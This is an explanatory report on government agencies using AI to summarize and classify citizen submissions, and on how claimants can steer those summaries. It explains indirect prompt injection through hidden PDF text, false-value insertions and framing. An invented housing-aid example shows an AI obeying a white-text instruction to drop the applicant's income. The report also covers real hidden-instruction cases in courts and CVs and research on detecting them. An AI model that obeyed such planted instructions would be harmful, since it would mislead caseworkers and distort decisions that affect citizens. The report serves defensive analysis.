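# Integrity of administrative decisions when AI summarizes citizen-submitted documents

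## How agencies use AI to read what citizens send

Government agencies receive more benefit letters, grant paperwork, consultation responses and petitions than their staff can easily read. In the last few years, some agencies have begun using AI to process these documents before they reach an official. An AI system, called the assistant, reads each submission (any document a member of the public sends to an agency) and prepares a summary, a label or a proposal. This goes to the caseworker, the official who handles the submission and makes or prepares the decision. Agencies that use these systems stress that a human makes the final decision. But the caseworker now works partly from the assistant's output, and people with an interest in the decision can write their submissions to influence the assistant as well as the caseworker.

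### What the model does

Most newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, compares this to predictive text on a phone. The comparison describes the mechanism correctly but understates what current models can do. To get a summary, the agency's software adds an instruction ("summarize this letter in five lines") to the text of the letter, and the model continues the combined text word by word. *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for local health agencies, lists summarizing among the open-ended tasks that suit such tools.

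Suppose a woman on housing benefit sends the agency a three-page letter, mostly about her landlord. On the second page, she mentions that her employer cut her hours in March and she now earns £940 a month. If the agency asks an AI to summarize the letter, the AI writes a few new sentences about a dispute with the landlord and a fall in income. If asked to classify the letter, it chooses one label from the agency's list, perhaps "change of circumstances". If asked to extract facts, it enters 940 in the field for monthly income.

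Summarizing gives the model the most discretion because it has to choose what to leave out. A caseworker who reads only the five-line summary can't tell what was omitted. The model also receives its instructions and the citizen's letter as one stream of text, so it can sometimes treat words in the letter as instructions, a problem known as prompt injection.

### Claims, comments and petitions

The harm an error does depends on the purpose of the submission. An individual claim concerns one person's entitlement, such as a benefit, a grant or asylum. The decision depends on facts about the applicant, and if a summary gets one of them wrong, the applicant bears the loss. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has asked for public input on "frontline decision making" by the officials who first decide applications for benefits, loans,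 grants and licenses (ACUS, 2026).

A public comment, or in Britain a consultation response, concerns a general rule or policy. Under the US notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments from anyone, and must consider them. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs the procedure, does not require agencies to consider the number of comments; the emphasis is on the distinct arguments people make. So a summary of ten thousand comments can correctly report the proportion holding each view and still fail because it omits the only comment pointing out a mistake in the rule.

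A petition asks officials to act, for instance by opening an investigation or repealing a regulation, and the decision at stake is whether the agency acts at all. None of the deployed systems described below is used to read petitions. Skerry mentions only as a theoretical possibility that agencies could use AI to look for patterns across petitions for rulemaking, and Public Citizen is sceptical of the idea. This is weak evidence that no official uses AI to read petitions, because pasting one into a general-purpose chatbot leaves no entry in a public register.

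### From the mailbox to the appeal

A submission passes through much the same stages at any agency. It arrives by post, upload or web form, and software converts it to text. For a scanned letter, the software recognizes characters in the image. For a PDF, it usually extracts whatever text the file contains, including any that a person looking at the page would not see. The model reads the text and produces a summary, a label or a filled-in checklist for a caseworker, who may or may not open the original. The caseworker decides, or passes a recommendation to someone who does. If the person affected objects, a senior official, a tribunal or a court may review the decision and will want to know what it was based on.

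A mistake made early in this chain is harder to detect at later steps. Someone comparing the scanned letter with the converted text could spot a misread figure in seconds, but a judge reading the decision a year later has much less information for detecting the error.

### Letters, interviews and grant reports

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the British benefit system, gives an unusually full account of the first steps in handling its post in *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record published in November 2025. "Whitemail" is DWP's name for post that has no automatic handling rules, loosely everything that isn't one of its own forms. The record describes two tools, both in live use when it was published, that process about 25,000 of these documents a day. Software first checks that the scanned image is compatible, converts it to text,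 including any handwriting, and removes personal data. The Vulnerability Scanner then looks for signs that the writer may need urgent help, under themes such as suicide and self-harm or domestic abuse, and adds matches to a daily list for staff. Letters that don't trigger it go to Whitemail Insights, which attaches one of nine labels, such as "change of address", so that staff can send each letter to the right benefit team.

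Both tools use BART to classify letters, not to summarize them. BART is an older Facebook model and very small by current standards, with about 406 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The software turns each label into a sentence, roughly "this letter is about a change of address", and BART scores how well the letter supports it. The classifier doesn't follow instructions the way a chatbot does, but the letter's wording still affects the score.

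DWP maintains that the tools neither make nor influence decisions on entitlement, and that they add to existing casework rather than replace it. This is easy to believe for the size of an award but less obvious for timing, since the scanner is meant to get some people help sooner, and a letter it misses stays in the ordinary queue. The testing before launch used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, which looks thin for a system of this size. DWP staff then reviewed the output by hand every day during a controlled period of live running and adjusted the thresholds.

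The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a model to write summaries of asylum interviews. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the interview transcript for the official deciding the claim. The claimant doesn't quite submit the transcript, but it contains the claimant's answers. The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). Since July 2025, caseworkers have also used a companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, to get answers to questions about country policy. It searches the government's documents, not the claimant's.

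Much of what the public knows beyond that comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants both tools suspended. Drawing on ministers' letters and freedom-of-information responses, the report identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and describes a rollout to all asylum caseworkers. It also reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, although 9% of those in the ministry's pilot had been inaccurate or incomplete. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) puts the number checked at 203. If both figures describe the same sample, the tool produced tens of thousands of summaries in its first months.

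People disagree about what those summaries do. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, which would make the summary only an aid. Illingworth describes the summary as what the decision-maker actually reads. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify the AI's output against the source, according to Open Rights Group's briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* (June 2026). Caseworkers could therefore read all the evidence without making the comparison that would catch a bad summary. The borders and immigration inspector may provide an outside check. The inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), but would not confirm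 that an inspection was under consideration.

The best-documented case in Spain involves Red.es, the public body responsible for digital transformation programmes. It uses generative AI on the paperwork that applicants to its Kit Consulting programme submit to justify their grants. The system writes an executive summary of each technical report and checks it for coherence, and a case officer then validates the result. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) describes this arrangement, drawing on a 2024 Red.es document. The paper also mentions NORAI, a network of AI agents that the Balearic Islands government wants for managing case files and drafting documents, but the evidence it cites is a call for tenders, not a running system.

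### Comments by the thousand

Britain's Consult tool uses GPT-4o to sort consultation responses into themes. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it. The model goes over the responses in several passes to draw up a list of themes and match each response to them. The Scottish Government was the first to use the tool on a live consultation, which was about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal and received over 2,000 responses to six open questions. Scottish officials checked and refined the themes before the tool sorted the responses, and they also read every response themselves.

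*Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a UK government press release from May 2025, describes the tool's results as "nearly identical" to the officials' own. That fairly describes how the themes ranked, but the tool and the human reviewers agreed less closely on individual responses. The tool scored 0.76 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the tool's theme assignments that the reviewers also made and the share of the reviewers' assignments that the tool found. Disagreements of that size can have little effect on a ranking of themes, but they matter more to someone whose response the tool put under the wrong theme.

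DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's official record, came out on the same day as the press release and listed the tool as pre-deployment, with a limited number of test users. The government was then planning wider use, so that status may well be out of date.

Contractors for American agencies once photocopied public comments, cut them apart and sorted the pieces into categories, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Language software now does much of that sorting. In July 2023, the CDC began work on a generative AI tool to identify the position each commenter took. Its team had already run topic and sentiment analysis on comments about a foreign quarantine rule. *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an inventory entry from HHS, the CDC's parent department, explains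 that the CDC chose a generative model because a classifier that staff train on one rule may not work on the next, where the arguments are different.

That entry still listed the tool at the "Implementation and Assessment" stage. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported that by August 2026 the CDC was using a generative tool to judge whether commenters support, oppose or are neutral about a proposed rule. Lee also reported that the Department of Transportation uses agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself, to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

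Region 8, a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), is piloting generative AI that summarizes comments and drafts replies to them. According to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), the inventory that EPA updated in April 2026 listed a second tool, for picking out "substantive material" in comments, as still awaiting deployment. EPA does not class the Region 8 pilot as high-impact because it says the output isn't the "principal basis" for decisions. The Home Office makes nearly the same argument about asylum summaries. The Education Department may also use AI to read what citizens send, but the evidence that Skerry cites is an allegation by a legal group that is suing the department for disclosure.

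### The case for using them

Agencies justify using AI mostly by the labour it could save. The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year and estimates that AI could save 75,000 staff days of analysis, which cost £20 million. That averages 150 days and £40,000 per consultation. DSIT adds that departments often need many months to read free-text responses, sort them by theme and count them by hand, and that outsourcing the whole process can cost millions each year.

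DSIT also ran a direct comparison, in which two policy advisers and the tool labelled the same sample of old consultation responses. Consult took three minutes where people took six hours, at one four-hundredth of the cost. Its choice of themes matched a senior adviser's 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two policy advisers. However, those two matched each other only 62% of the time, and they skipped or mishandled 29 of 1,200 responses, an error the tool did not make. On this evidence, Consult is slightly worse than a good policy adviser at labelling responses but much cheaper, which is a reasonable trade for a first sort of several thousand responses.

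DWP argues that AI means less time sorting post by hand and quicker help for people in trouble, but it gives no figure for the time saved.

In the United States, the pressure to use AI comes from the volume of comments, which varies widely between proposed rules. Marcum and Paine counted the comments on proposed rules published on regulations.gov, the main federal portal, and found an average of about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Very large, organized responses to a small number of dockets, the files that collect the material on each proposed rule, have become more common, while agencies have not opened more dockets. An agency with forty technical comments has little need of an AI summary, but one with several hundred thousand has to sort them before anyone can read the important ones.

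How much time any of these tools saves depends on how much people stop reading. The Scottish officials read every response to check the tool, but the UK government's press release said Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing each response individually. They would still review the themes and the sorting through a dashboard. It's hard to see how the tool could save 75,000 days if officials kept reading everything. Erickson (2026), a set of slides on AI in comment processing, quotes a more cautious interviewee who refuses to let AI read the letters for them and uses it as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find the passage they need. This saves less time, but the person doing the work still sees what the writer wrote.

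## How words in a submission can change what the AI reports

When officials stop reading every submission, they depend on the assistant to report their contents correctly. The person who wrote a submission can interfere with that, sometimes without meaning to, and this is possible because of how the agency's software assembles the text it sends to the model.

### Instructions and evidence in one input

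*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a simple summarizing tool works. The software adds the document's text, *d*, to the end of the developer's prompt, *p*, making a single string, *p‖d*. It then splits the string into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and the model produces its answer from all of them. Some developers put markers around the document, but these are only more tokens in the same string. If *d* contains a request, the model has two requests in its input and may carry out the document's instead of the developer's.

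A caseworker who found a sentence in a claimant's letter ordering her to approve the claim would know that claimants don't give her orders. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there, explains that a language model, by contrast, doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to give their own words priority over a document's, which makes mistakes less likely, but David C sees this as laying a distinction over a technology that inherently lacks it.

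The weakness is hard to remove because it comes from the models' ability to follow written instructions. That same ability makes them useful, because it lets one general model summarize housing claims and sort consultation responses without separate training for each.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual worry was a user typing manipulative text into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the version that matters to agencies, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in something the system will read later, without using the system directly. In their tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, instructions on a web page affected the model even if the user couldn't see them. They warned that an attacker could make a model give arbitrarily wrong summaries or hide particular facts, and that the risk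 grows when the user has trouble checking the original, for example because it is long, as many case files are.

A claimant can get words to the assistant more easily than an attacker who plants them on a web page and has to hope that the system finds it, because the agency invites the claimant's submission and routinely passes it to the assistant.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to get a model to produce harmful content that its developer trained it to refuse. Jacob and colleagues point out that an injection doesn't need to get past that training. A false summary of a housing claim, for example, contains nothing that a safety filter would flag as dangerous.

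### Where the problem stands in 2026

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a website's form field. NIST (2025), the US standards agency's guide to attacks on AI, calls the underlying flaws similar because both arise when data and instructions share a channel. David C considers the comparison dangerous because web developers largely solved SQL injection with a technique that prevents the database from running a visitor's input as a command, and he thinks language models may never have an equivalent. The two views are compatible, since NIST is describing the flaw's cause and David C is warning about the remedy.

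David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into doing something he lacks the power to do himself. In a benefits office, the claimant can't write in the official summary of her case, but the assistant can. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

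The Open Worldwide Application Security Project published a new edition of its widely used list of security risks in August (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is at the top for the third year in a row, although it wouldn't make the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP explains that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if few people were trying. Agencies have another reason to distrust the count, because a steered summary looks like any other and may never be recorded as an incident. OWASP recommends that developers assume the boundary between instructions and data will eventually fail, and limit what the model can do when it does.

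*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, provides direct evidence. In the public competition it describes, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models by planting instructions in material the models were processing. Every model was hijacked at least once. Some models were far more resistant than others, and the more capable models were not always safer.

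The models in the competition were using tools, writing code and operating computers, and none of those tasks is much like summarizing a letter. An agency can't infer from one success among thousands of attempts how often a claimant would succeed with a single try. She normally doesn't see the summary, so she can't adjust her wording and send it again. But CAISI also found that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones. Someone could therefore practise on a public chatbot and send the agency only the version that worked.

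### Tools that can only choose a label

The BART model that DWP uses to sort post is much harder to hijack. The letter and the sentence for each theme go into the model together, much as a document and a prompt would, but the model can only score whether the letter supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. If a letter contains an instruction to report that the claim is approved, the model still only scores the letter for each theme, because it cannot write "approved".

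The wording of a letter can still change its label. Someone who adds a few lines about despair to a routine letter might get onto the daily list of people who may be vulnerable, and someone in real trouble who writes about it indirectly might stay off. A DWP analytics team assesses the list before it goes to the benefit teams, and each entry refers to the scanned original, so staff can catch an exaggeration fairly easily. But nothing prompts anyone to look at a letter that the scanner missed, because it isn't on the list.

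DWP also considered a T5 model that would have received the sorting task as a written prompt. A model of that kind, or a modern chatbot model choosing from a list, would again receive the letter and an instruction in the same input. The agency's software can reject any answer that isn't one of the nine labels, which keeps invented text away from staff. But it can't detect whether the model picked a valid label because it fit the letter or because the letter contained an instruction to pick it.

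The drawback of a pure classifier is that it reports very little. It can label a letter "change of circumstances", but it can't tell the caseworker that an employer cut the writer's hours in March.

### When the person and the machine read different documents

A caseworker who opens the original may not see the words that the model received. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) traces this to the design of the PDF format. A PDF contains drawing commands that place the shapes of letters on a page. It separately contains information for turning those shapes back into text for searching, copying and screen readers. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to match. A PDF viewer uses the drawing commands, while the software that prepares a document for a language model usually uses the text information.

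Hidden text is text that software extracts from a file but that a person looking at the page doesn't see. The most common form is text in the same colour as its background, such as white on white, according to *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden text. Writers can also make the letters tiny, cover them with an image or put them outside the part of the page that the viewer displays. Some PDFs have layers that the viewer keeps switched off, and any file can carry metadata, such as a title and an author's name, which some systems pass to the model along with the text. A caseworker can sometimes find white text by selecting the whole page, but few people check routine documents such as tenancy agreements this way.

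Software can also misread a file that has no hidden text. The text stored in the file can differ from the words shown on the page, or the software can read the parts of a normal-looking page in a different order than a person would. The second problem can happen without any intent to deceive, because the order of the text inside a PDF often depends on how a program generated the file. If a payslip has one column for this year and one for last year, software that reads down the columns instead of across may attach a figure to the wrong year.

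Liu and Ming built test files for 25 such discrepancies and sent them to seven commercial AI services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of them, and the worst to 21. They counted a discrepancy if it changed the answer even once in ten tries, but most of those counted did so at least eight times. In 1,260 runs with the manipulation removed from the files, the false content never appeared. The planted text consisted of ordinary claims and answers, with no commands to obey, and the models simply reported it.

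Exposure to this kind of manipulation depended mainly on the software that converts the file, and less on which model reads the result. An agency that buys a better model but keeps its old PDF converter may be no safer.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that converting a PDF to plain text also discards the position, colour and size of the letters, which would show that a passage was invisible. After conversion, a sentence in white type looks like any other, so a guardrail (a filter that screens submitted text for instructions before the main model reads it) can judge only the wording. When the researchers gave one such filter, PromptGuard, only the extracted text, it missed many of the hidden instructions.

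Newer assistants resist some hidden text but not all of it. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a visible optional challenge. The PDF's text layer also contained a sixth problem and several instructions addressed to an AI, including one to identify itself. Neither assistant visibly followed those instructions, but both solved the sixth problem, while noting that it wasn't on the visible page. Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant, so the test doesn't show how often this happens. It does suggest that rejecting obvious commands isn't enough, because hidden text can look like part of the document, as the sixth problem did in the quiz and a line about income would in a benefit claim.

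Documents sent on paper avoid most of this risk. White text doesn't show up in print, so hidden text is unlikely to work in the post that DWP scans. An agency can get much the same protection for electronic files by converting each page to an image before the AI reads it. Liu and Ming found that this only partly protected one commercial chat product, apparently because the service reverted to text extraction for some documents.

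Character recognition also makes mistakes. Thienpreecha and Subramanian list layout, font, colour and resolution among the things that can affect what the model receives. A smudge can accidentally turn an income of 1,720 into 1,120. The software may also read print that is too pale for a hurried reader.

### Four ways to steer a summary

The most direct method is an embedded instruction, which is text in a submission written to tell an AI what to do. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's AI to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview. For a test on benefit claims, Cisneros-González and colleagues wrote embedded instructions in several styles, including blunt commands, messages that impersonate an authority and requests with a respectable-sounding pretext. The instruction may also come from someone other than the applicant,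 since a claim often includes papers from a landlord or an employer, and one of them could contain an instruction to treat the claim as a duplicate and archive it.

Hiding an instruction in a submission is deceptive because the writer wants the assistant to act on words that the caseworker can't see. Visible instructions are harder to judge. Suppose a letter ends by asking any computer that summarizes it to mention the writer's court hearing on 12 May. If the hearing is real, the request is reasonable and conceals nothing. A visible order to report that the claim meets every requirement goes beyond advocacy, because the writer is trying to dictate what the caseworker's own tool reports rather than persuade the caseworker.

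In a false-value insertion, the writer puts a plausible but false fact in an attachment, and the assistant reports it instead of the official entry. That entry is called the authoritative field, the place in the case file, such as declared income, that should prevail over other text. A filter that looks for commands will miss the insertion because it contains no instruction.

Inserting a value the writer knows to be false is deceptive, but it differs from an ordinary false declaration. When someone enters a false income on the form, the record itself is wrong, and a summary that repeats the figure reports the form accurately. With a false-value insertion, the declaration is correct but the summary is wrong. An applicant accused of fraud by the agency could point out that she declared the right amount. Cisneros-González and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is clearest when the false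 value contradicts an official entry. If the form never asked about the fact, no such entry exists, and the case looks much more like a simple lie.

Liu and Ming's definition helps show why this method is hard to detect. Let *V(D)* be the set of claims that a person can see in document *D*, and *X(D)* the set of claims in the text that the software extracts. The extraction is sound if *X(D)* contains no material claim that is missing from *V(D)* or contradicts it. It is complete if it omits nothing from *V(D)* whose absence would change the result. They apply the same two conditions to the model's answer. These conditions work well for hidden text, which is in *X(D)* but not in *V(D)*. But when a false income is printed plainly in an attachment, *V(D)* contains two incomes and contradicts itself. Comparing the summary with the visible file can't settle which figure is right. The agency also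 needs a rule about which source counts and a record of the document and passage each figure came from.

Persuasive framing is usually legitimate. A claimant may call her rent crushing, put her best point first and leave out her landlord's side of the story. Caseworkers expect this and allow for it, but a summary can remove the signs of persuasion they rely on. If the letter reads "I have always understood that I qualify" and the summary reads "the applicant qualifies", the summary presents the claimant's opinion as a finding in the agency's own neutral prose. Greshake and colleagues worried that people would trust model-written text too much because of its confident tone.

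Framing becomes deceptive when an applicant invents support from an authority, for example by stating that the housing office has already confirmed her eligibility when it hasn't. This is a false statement to the caseworker as well as to the assistant, so it is closer to ordinary fraud than the other methods are. The assistant adds a risk because it may repeat the statement without mentioning that the only source is the applicant's letter.

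A writer can also steer a summary through length or placement. A five-line summary of a forty-page submission has to omit nearly everything, and may well omit an unwelcome fact on page 31. Even if every sentence in the summary is true, it fails Liu and Ming's completeness condition if the missing fact would have changed the result. An applicant who mentions an inheritance on page 31 has still disclosed it, so burying it there is sharp practice more than deception. It is also almost impossible to prove that the applicant buried it on purpose. Most people who send forty pages are anxious or have complicated lives, and the woman in the earlier example, who mentioned her reduced hours on the second page of a letter about her landlord, wasn't trying to hide anything.

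### A housing-aid file and three summaries

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to tenants under 35 who earn no more than €1,500 a month. A 27-year-old tenant applies and enters €1,720 in the form's field for declared income. She attaches her tenancy agreement, which shows a rent of €650, and a letter from her employer that puts her pay at €1,390 a month. The form is the authoritative field, and by that figure she is €220 over the limit. A correct summary would look like this:

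> The tenant is 27 and pays €650 a month in rent. Her declared income is €1,720 a month, €220 above the limit, but a letter from her employer gives €1,390. The file does not explain the difference. The tenancy agreement is attached.

Now suppose that the figure in the employer's letter is false, and that the assistant uses it in place of the declared income:

> Tenant, 27, rent €650 a month. Income is €1,390 a month, within the €1,500 limit. Tenancy agreement and employer's letter attached.

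This is a false-value insertion. Each figure in the summary has a source in the file, so nothing looks odd. But a caseworker who compares the income with the form will find the error in seconds.

In another version of the file, the letter also contains an embedded instruction in white type, telling the AI to leave out the income and treat the requirements as met. If the model obeys, the caseworker might receive this:

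> Tenant, 27, rent €650 a month. Tenancy agreement and proof of income attached. The application meets all requirements.

Here the caseworker has no income figure to compare with the form. She has to notice that it is missing, or redo the assessment that the assistant was supposed to spare her. The employer's letter looks ordinary if she opens it.

The two incomes may also differ for an innocent reason. The tenant's employer may have cut her hours after she filled in the form, in which case €1,390 is her real income and she qualifies for the allowance. An assistant that always reported the form's figure and ignored the letter would resist the false-value insertion, but it would also omit the evidence this tenant needs. The correct summary gives the declared income first, then the conflicting figure and its source. The caseworker can then ask for a recent payslip.

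## Hidden instructions found in real documents

The housing file is invented, but people have hidden text meant for AI systems in real court filings, CVs and academic papers. The most detailed records come from courts, because judges who find such text usually describe it in a public ruling.

### A lawsuit in Connecticut

Matthew Elliott, who represents himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. He asked Connecticut's Superior Court for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to do something the rules require, but the chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default". *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the motion contained instructions in white 3-point type. They told any AI reviewing the filing to make its output agree with Elliott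 and to work toward "remediation" of the clerk's refusal. Elliott put the instructions under the heading and again at the end, and included a shorter version in a second filing that day.

White text leaves a gap on a printed page. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white spaces while reviewing the docket on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), a legal alert by the lawyer who drew attention to the case. Koebler credits a court employee with finding the text. In both accounts, a person found it without software.

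On 31 July, Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing on 4 August and warned him about concealing text. Elliott then hid a line of nonsense in another filing. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with the hidden message "hi :) i hope yo ucant see me" and one with a hidden link to a SpongeBob video.

Elliott told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI as a "dutiful citizen". Some of the court's orders had contained only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He said the later messages were a joke. Spader did not find the audit story credible.

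Elliott also defended the audit in an email to Koebler. He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the instruction, and if it did use one, the AI would encounter the instruction and so confirm its use. He was wrong about the first case, because the court used no AI on the filings and discovered the instruction anyway. In the second case, he ignored what would happen if the AI followed the instruction. It would side with him, and people reading its summary would not know why. A real audit could have asked the AI for a harmless sign that it had read the page.

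Connecticut's new court rules on AI require people to verify what an AI produces, which addresses problems such as invented citations but not text planted to mislead another person's AI. Spader therefore relied on the court's inherent authority, the duty of candour and the good-faith certification that sections 4-2(b) and 4-9 of the Connecticut Practice Book require of everyone who files a document. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private approach to the judge that the other side can't see or answer. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes him as saying that Elliott was free to address any AI "in plain, visible words", and that hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a malicious purpose. On that reasoning, a claimant who openly asks an AI to mention her court date has done nothing wrong.

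As a sanction, Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott's lawsuit continues, but he must now bring every pleading and exhibit to the clerk's office on paper, where white text isn't visible. Spader called the sanction "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct".

The hidden instruction did not affect any ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings, though Spader did use Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian judgment for his decision. In his view, "the wrong lies in the attempt". The case is good evidence that an ordinary person with a grievance will try this. Elliott had no lawyer, had lost on a procedural point and suspected that nobody was reading what he sent, and many benefit claimants could say the same. The case can't show whether the instruction would have worked. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections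 In Court Filings* (2026) mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some AI models detected hidden instructions and others did not.

### Brazilian courts

The judgment that Spader had translated came from a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará. On 12 May 2026, the court fined two lawyers for white text in a worker's statement of claim. Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) describes the text as an attempt to make any AI tool prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. The fine was 10% of the claim's value, or about R$84,250.

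*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the court's own AI as the target, but a request for a weak defence makes more sense if the lawyers expected the employer's side to use AI. According to an article published by OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso, the employer never answered the claim, so the request could hardly have worked in this case.

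A case from Bahia is closer to the situation in a government agency, because the court uses AI on the documents it receives. A 2026 judgment of the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the state's labour appeals court, describes an appeal that contained an instruction in white text below the lawyer's name to grant everything the appeal requested. While the judge's staff were preparing a draft decision, an AI tool called Galileu flagged "anomalous imperative behaviour" in the document. They pasted the text into Microsoft Word and found the instruction. The judges ignored it, decided the appeal on the evidence and awarded the worker overtime pay. They also fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim plus R$30,000. The lead judge wanted to fine the worker as well, but her two colleagues outvoted her because he had played no part in hiding the instruction.

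Galileu, an assistant in daily use, found an embedded instruction and reported it to the staff. This is encouraging, but the judgment can't show how many others the assistant has missed.

Brazilian courts and lawyers began to treat the practice as a general problem within a few weeks. On 5 May, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note for judges in Minas Gerais, described rulings on hidden prompts as scarce. By 25 May, Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026) called the practice increasingly common and cited a São Paulo civil court that had ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition. In June, the bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for using them, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*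 (2026). According to the Bahia judgment, other courts have also found hidden commands, including the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of the country's highest. More lawyers may have been trying it, but more courts probably also started checking after the Parauapebas fine made the national news.

### CVs and academic papers

Court rulings can't show how common hidden text is, because they cover only cases where somebody found it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic search for hidden text in 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 83,000 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

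The researchers' main detector first uses ordinary software to check the PDF for text that a person probably can't see, such as type smaller than 4 points, letters almost the same colour as the background, or words in a part of the page that looks blank. GPT-5 then reads only the suspicious passages and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a watermark fragment. A second detector uses an AI model to compare pictures of the pages with the extracted text and identify what is missing from the pictures. It costs 134 times as much per CV, so the researchers used the main detector for the full count.

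The researchers ran both detectors on about 62,000 CVs and checked samples by hand. They found deliberate hidden text in all 100 sampled CVs that both detectors had flagged, and in 60 of 100 that only the cheaper detector had flagged. They found no hidden text in a sample of 100 that neither had flagged. Overall, they estimate that 86% of the cheaper detector's flags are correct.

The cheaper detector flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1% of the full collection. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but I would be more cautious because removing the estimated false alarms lowers it to 0.9%.

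The true figure could also be higher. A check of 100 unflagged CVs found no hidden text, but as many as 3% of all unflagged CVs could still contain it, which would be more than the detector caught.

More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no hidden instruction, only content such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019 to get past software that searches for keywords. Based on the percentages for each collection, only about 140 of all the CVs, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an instruction to an AI. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article for Duke University, where some of the researchers work, Kingery (2026) greatly overstates this number by describing the whole 1% as containing hidden instructions.

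In the applicant-tracking data, the share of CVs with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the job-matching data, the share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation.

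Kingery reports that the number of CVs with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If the total number of CVs grew about tenfold over the same period, the share with hidden text fell. The share is the better guide to how likely any one document is to contain hidden text, while the count matters more to whoever has to investigate.

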